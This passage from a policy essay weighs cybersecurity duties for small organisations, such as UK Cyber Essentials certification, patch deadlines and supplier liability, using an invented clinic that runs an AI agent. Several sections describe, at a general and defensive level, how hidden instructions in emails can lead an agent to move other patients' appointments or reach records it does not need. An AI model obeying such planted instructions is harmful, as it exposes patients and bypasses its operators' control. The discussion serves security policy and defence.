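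A mandate avoids some of this problem because careless organisations have to take part too. St James's Place, a British wealth manager, requires Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partner firms and told IASME that security incidents had fallen by around 80%. This is the nearest thing to evidence about a mandate, but it is one company's account of its own policy. Other changes over the same period could have contributed, and IASME does not say how many incidents there were.

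### What researchers have tested

The first evaluation of the controls themselves, *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019), used flaws that are now more than a decade old. With British government funding, Such, Ciholas and colleagues studied four small firms: a finance company, a specialist scientific group, a web developer and a hotel business. They reviewed each firm's network and settings and interviewed staff. They then drew 200 flaws at random from the 10,488 published in the two years before 2015, and found that 137 affected at least one of the firms.

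Two researchers, working independently, judged whether the five controls would have dealt with each flaw. The controls would have fully mitigated 95 of the 137 flaws, partly mitigated 40 and left two untouched, both faults in products that nobody could repair. Of the 40 partly mitigated flaws, 38 depended on a vendor releasing a fix. DSIT quotes an earlier report on the same research as showing that the controls mitigated 99% of flaws, which seems to count partial mitigation as success.

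The exercise involved no attacks. Such and colleagues assumed that the firms followed the rules almost perfectly, and left out phishing, insiders and targeted attacks. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* objects that the researchers picked flaws at random, whereas criminals choose the ones worth the effort. It also calls the four firms hypothetical, which is unfair because they were real and only their use of the controls was imagined.

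The ranking of the controls would probably change for an agent. Installing updates contributed most to mitigating the 137 flaws, and access control contributed least. But a hidden instruction in an email can work without a software flaw, and the harm it can do depends mostly on what the agent's account can open. Access control, which ranked last in 2019, is therefore probably the most valuable control for the clinic.

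DSIT's 2024 evaluation, the main later one, measured opinions. Consultants surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Among the holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. Holders also thought they would very likely have adopted the controls without the scheme. The organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their own security, which the evaluation attributes to overconfidence.

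The consultants did not try to count prevented attacks, because many organisations suffer few attacks and may not report them. They reached certificate holders mainly through the companies that had certified them, so satisfied customers may be overrepresented. The survey is better evidence of why people apply for certification. The most common main reason, given by 35%, was that a government contract required it.

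Studies of real incidents are more informative. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* compares 11 industry studies and seven academic ones, many of which link organisations' security to insurance claims or infected computers. The two measures that consistently performed best were installing updates quickly and reducing what attackers can reach, for instance by closing ports and removing unneeded services. In one insurer's data, organisations that ran software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

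A study of Microsoft accounts found that multi-factor login cut the risk of a break-in by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared 11 controls across whole organisations, multi-factor login had the weakest association with fewer claims. This may be because an organisation can truthfully report having it while leaving an old account without it. The review concludes that mandating specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk, because how an organisation applies a control matters more than whether it has it.

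That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Few of the 18 studies could separate cause from correlation, and none tested a mandate by randomly requiring some organisations to adopt controls and comparing them with the rest. Both authors also have ties to Coalition, an insurer whose data the review uses, although insurers don't sell the measures the review favours. A survey of Israeli firms suggests the opposite. Of the firms with six easy controls, including updates and two-factor login, 42% reported an attack in the past year, compared with 80% of firms without them. These firms also chose their own controls, so the comparison has the same weakness as the 92% figure.

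None of these studies measured the effect of a baseline on incidents involving AI agents, so the case for using one to protect an agent rests on reasoning about what each control blocks.

The government could run a better test cheaply. It began subsidising certificates in November 2026, and if more organisations apply than it can afford to subsidise, it could choose among them by lottery. Suppose 5,000 applicants won and 5,000 lost, and 1% of the losers, or 50, had a serious incident within a year. If certification halved the risk, about 25 winners would have one, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Some winners would never finish certification and some losers would pay for certification themselves, which would make the effect harder to detect, but the result would still be better evidence than any now available.

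### Who takes part, and what it costs

Few small organisations know the scheme exists. DSIT's survey of late 2025 found that 17% of businesses had heard of Cyber Essentials. The figure was 14% among those with fewer than ten staff and 25% among those with 10 to 49. Only 5% of all businesses said they held the certificate. Far more had some of the protections: 47% used two-factor login for at least some systems, 34% had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, and 24% reported controls in all five areas.

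Even the 5% may be too high. In the survey, 12% of businesses with 10 to 49 staff reported holding the certificate. CyberSmart, which sells help with certification, compared the number of certificates issued in the year to June 2026 with the number of businesses and got about 7% for the same group. One organisation can hold several certificates, so the true share is probably below 7%.

A fund launched on 3 November 2026 temporarily gives small and medium-sized enterprises 75% off a new certificate. Entrepreneur UK's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* gives the discounted price as £80 to £125 plus VAT, which implies a full price of £320 to £500. According to techUK's *Government launches package to support SMEs with cyber resilience* (2026), the fund holds £2.4 million and closes at the end of March 2027, or earlier if the money runs out.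 If all of it went on discounts, it would cover between 6,400 and 10,000 certificates, enough for fewer than 1% of the 1.4 million British businesses that have employees.

A second grant of £7 million runs until March 2029. It pays the full cost of certification and provides an adviser, but only for selected suppliers of large organisations that have signed a government pledge. The invented clinic would probably have to use the discount. Both schemes are for businesses, so a school or parish council should check whether it qualifies before relying on either.

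The fee costs the clinic less than the contractor's time does. If the contractor needed 20 hours to list devices, replace the shared login, turn on multi-factor login everywhere and answer the questions, that would be five weeks of paid time. The discount doesn't cover any of it, and the clinic has to repeat the work when the certificate expires after a year.

Whether an owner thinks this worthwhile depends on which figures they see. The government's campaign puts the average cost of a significant cyber incident at £195,000. In DSIT's survey, businesses' median estimate of the cost of their most disruptive breach was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. DSIT warns that the survey is poor at capturing rare, very expensive incidents. But an owner who has had two or three harmless phishing emails may reasonably decide that five weeks of IT help is better spent elsewhere. The figures also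 leave out harm to other people. A leak of the clinic's 12,000 medical histories might seriously harm patients even if the clinic lost little money.

### Is 14 days still short enough?

Cyber Essentials gives organisations 14 days to install a serious security fix, and attackers now have many more flaws to choose from. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

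If the share of flaws that attackers use stayed at 1.4% while the total rose to 100,000, attackers would use about 1,400 of them, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. A small office would then have at least twice as many dangerous flaws to keep up with, mixed in with tens of thousands that it could safely leave for a month.

A uniform deadline handles that mixture badly. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* argues that rules such as "fix severe flaws within so many days" waste effort because the usual severity score poorly predicts which flaws attackers will use. It favours public lists such as the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a US government agency's list of flaws that attackers are already using. The review also cites Marsh's finding that organisations that fixed severe flaws within seven days made fewer claims, although this does not show whether seven days is better than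 14.

The 14-day window seems too long for some software, since attack code for the OpenClaw flaws of January 2026 was public before the 14 days were up. A sensible rule would keep 14 days as the outer limit but require fixes to be installed within about two days if attackers are already using the flaw and outsiders can reach the software. Automatic updates would meet both limits for most of the clinic's computers. A self-hosted agent is harder because it depends on the contractor's weekly visits. A fix released just after one visit waits seven days for the next, or 14 if a holiday cancels that visit. The clinic could meet the two-day limit only by letting the agent update itself, paying for emergency visits or switching the agent off until the contractor came.

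A shorter deadline would also not help the two-thirds of businesses that have no 14-day policy yet. Getting them to apply fixes within 14 days would probably prevent more harm than getting the rest to do it within two. No deadline helps before a fix exists, but keeping the agent's control page off the internet protects the agent from strangers in the meantime.

### Binding the operator

One argument for putting the duty on the clinic is that patients suffer if their records leak, but they can't inspect the clinic's settings or easily compare its security with other clinics'. The clinic is also the only party that knows which accounts it connected to the agent and why. A supplier can build a tool with narrow permissions, but it can't stop a practice manager from giving the agent her own login if the mail system allows it.

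The government has tried persuasion since the scheme began in 2014, but DSIT found that 46% of businesses that recalled seeing government security guidance had done nothing in response. Requirements do change behaviour, as the 35% who certified mainly for government contracts show. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, complained in The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* that the government had offered plenty of incentives but no penalties.

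Even so, Jarnecki was not sure that making Cyber Essentials compulsory would justify the cost of enforcing it. CyberSmart counts 46,245 certificates in a year, and certifying every business with employees would take about 30 times as many. Without that capacity, a mandate would rely on organisations to report their own compliance, and the weak results for multi-factor login suggest that even a truthful "yes" can mean little. A clinic with four hours of IT help might spend them on the paperwork instead of on securing the agent.

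A duty need not come with a new inspectorate. Insurers, funders and large customers already ask small organisations for evidence of their security and could check a few more points. The duty could also be much shorter than a full security baseline, requiring a clinic to list its agents, give each one its own login with only the access it needs, and name someone who can stop them. The practice manager could show an insurer all of this in ten minutes.

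### Binding the supplier

The opposing view is that security should not depend on the user's expertise. Pirch and colleagues tested four agents, found that several protections failed, and concluded that running such agents safely takes detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration. A law cannot give a receptionist that knowledge, but a supplier can change a default once and protect every customer who installs the product.

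Pirch and colleagues also show that much of the repair work is familiar. Operating systems have long kept programs' data separate and run risky tasks with fewer privileges. All four agents mixed trusted and untrusted text in the same context and checked file access with the same privileges they used to process incoming messages. Developers could correct the second fault with established methods, but an operator would have to rewrite the product to do so.

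Jarnecki is more confident about regulating this side of the market. He told The Record that market incentives had not worked for software security and that Britain had been too cautious about regulation. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* suggests making vendors liable for insecure software under clear rules, partly because a government can't easily tell the public which products to avoid when the evidence against them is only a correlation.

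One objection to making suppliers carry the duty is that they don't know how customers will use their products. A sandbox that suits an appointment agent may ruin a programming tool, and a supplier that fears being sued might forbid medical use in its terms without changing the product. Another objection is that volunteers who give away code can't carry the liability of a company that sells it, though their code may have serious flaws. OpenClaw, which is free, had more than 100 recorded flaws within about six months of its release, 46 of them high-severity or critical. If the law exempts volunteers, a clinic that wants to save money may move to the least protected product.

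Mandates are also limited by what suppliers can build. Pirch and colleagues consider some of what agents do insecure by design, and no supplier can yet guarantee that a model will ignore a hidden instruction. A workable duty would cover what the supplier controls, such as safe defaults, access tokens with narrow permissions, logs and timely fixes, but would not require an agent that nobody can fool.

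### Shared services and money first

Supporters of the third position argue that small organisations are short of people, and that a duty would not add to the contractor's four hours a week. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* attributes much of the success of software updating to government support. The American government pays for the catalogue that gives each flaw a number and for a centre that helps vendors release fixes, and organisations everywhere use both.

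Some governments go further and do part of the work. Indiana's state programme, Cybertrack, assesses the security of its local governments. Researchers at Indiana University helped build it, and CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* explains that they could not sensibly adopt any existing standard whole, even the well-prioritised CIS controls, because they needed an assessment small bodies could complete. In Britain, IASME reports that a funded programme took 311 small and vulnerable organisations through Cyber Essentials Plus for free in 2023/24.

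Abu Dhabi has the clearest example for agents. Its Department of Government Enablement is securing AI systems across more than 50 government entities through monitoring, auditing, limits on what models may do and the ability to shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *AI agents could be tricked into accessing sensitive UAE government data* (2026). The official in charge, Najyb Al Maskari, said serious problems arise when organisations build agents and then leave them to run. A clinic whose contractor is away four days in five leaves its agents to run in the same way. The department has published no results, and it has authority over those entities that no ministry has over a private clinic.

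Central services also depend on each year's budget. The American centre that shared threat warnings with local governments lost more than two-thirds of its members after its federal funding stopped in 2025. A village that had relied on it had to find the money and skills at short notice. A central service with access to 50 organisations is also a tempting target, for the same reason that an MSP's server is.

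Britain has so far committed more money to national defences than to helping individual offices. Entrepreneur UK reports that the autumn 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which is to monitor and respond to uncontrolled bots, and £70 million for a centre that will track weaknesses across the country. The November package for small firms came to £9.4 million. The national unit may one day warn a clinic about a dangerous agent, but it won't check whether the clinic's own agent can open medical notes.

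### Which failures each approach would have prevented

The table applies the three positions to things that could go wrong in the clinic. The operator's duty is Cyber Essentials as it stands. The supplier's duty covers safe defaults, narrow permissions and prompt fixes. The shared service is hypothetical and would set up agents, scan for exposed pages and answer alerts at any hour.

| Failure in the clinic | Operator's duty | Supplier's duty | Shared service |
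|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the practice manager's login | Probably prevented, if the assessor treats an agent as a user | Prevented only if the product refuses such logins | Prevented at setup |
| The agent's sandbox is off | Not prevented | Prevented | Prevented at setup |
| Strangers can open the control page | Partly prevented | Mostly prevented | Found by a scan |
| A hidden instruction moves other patients' appointments | Not prevented | Prevented if the booking tool checks the sender | Noticed sooner |
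| A thief steals the supplier's access tokens | Not prevented | Made less likely and less harmful | Noticed sooner |
| An alert arrives while the contractor is away | No help | No help | Somebody responds |
| The agent gets access to 12,000 records that it doesn't need | Prevented only if somebody questions the need | Not prevented | Prevented if the clinic asks for advice |

On this test, the operator's existing duty helps least, because it was written to address passwords and unpatched computers. The supplier's duty should come first, because it deals with faults that the clinic could never have found on its own and takes none of the contractor's time. But the failure in the last row would hurt the most patients, and it comes from a choice that only the clinic makes, so the clinic should still have some duties even if suppliers do everything the law could require.

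The order of these measures also matters. Product rules take years, as the EU's timetable shows, and clinics are connecting agents now. A government could start with a service that offers one-hour reviews of an agent's setup and answers emergency calls, then make the short duty on operators binding once small organisations can get that help. If the duty came first, the clinic would be legally required to narrow its agent's access but would have only a contractor, working four hours a week, to figure out how.
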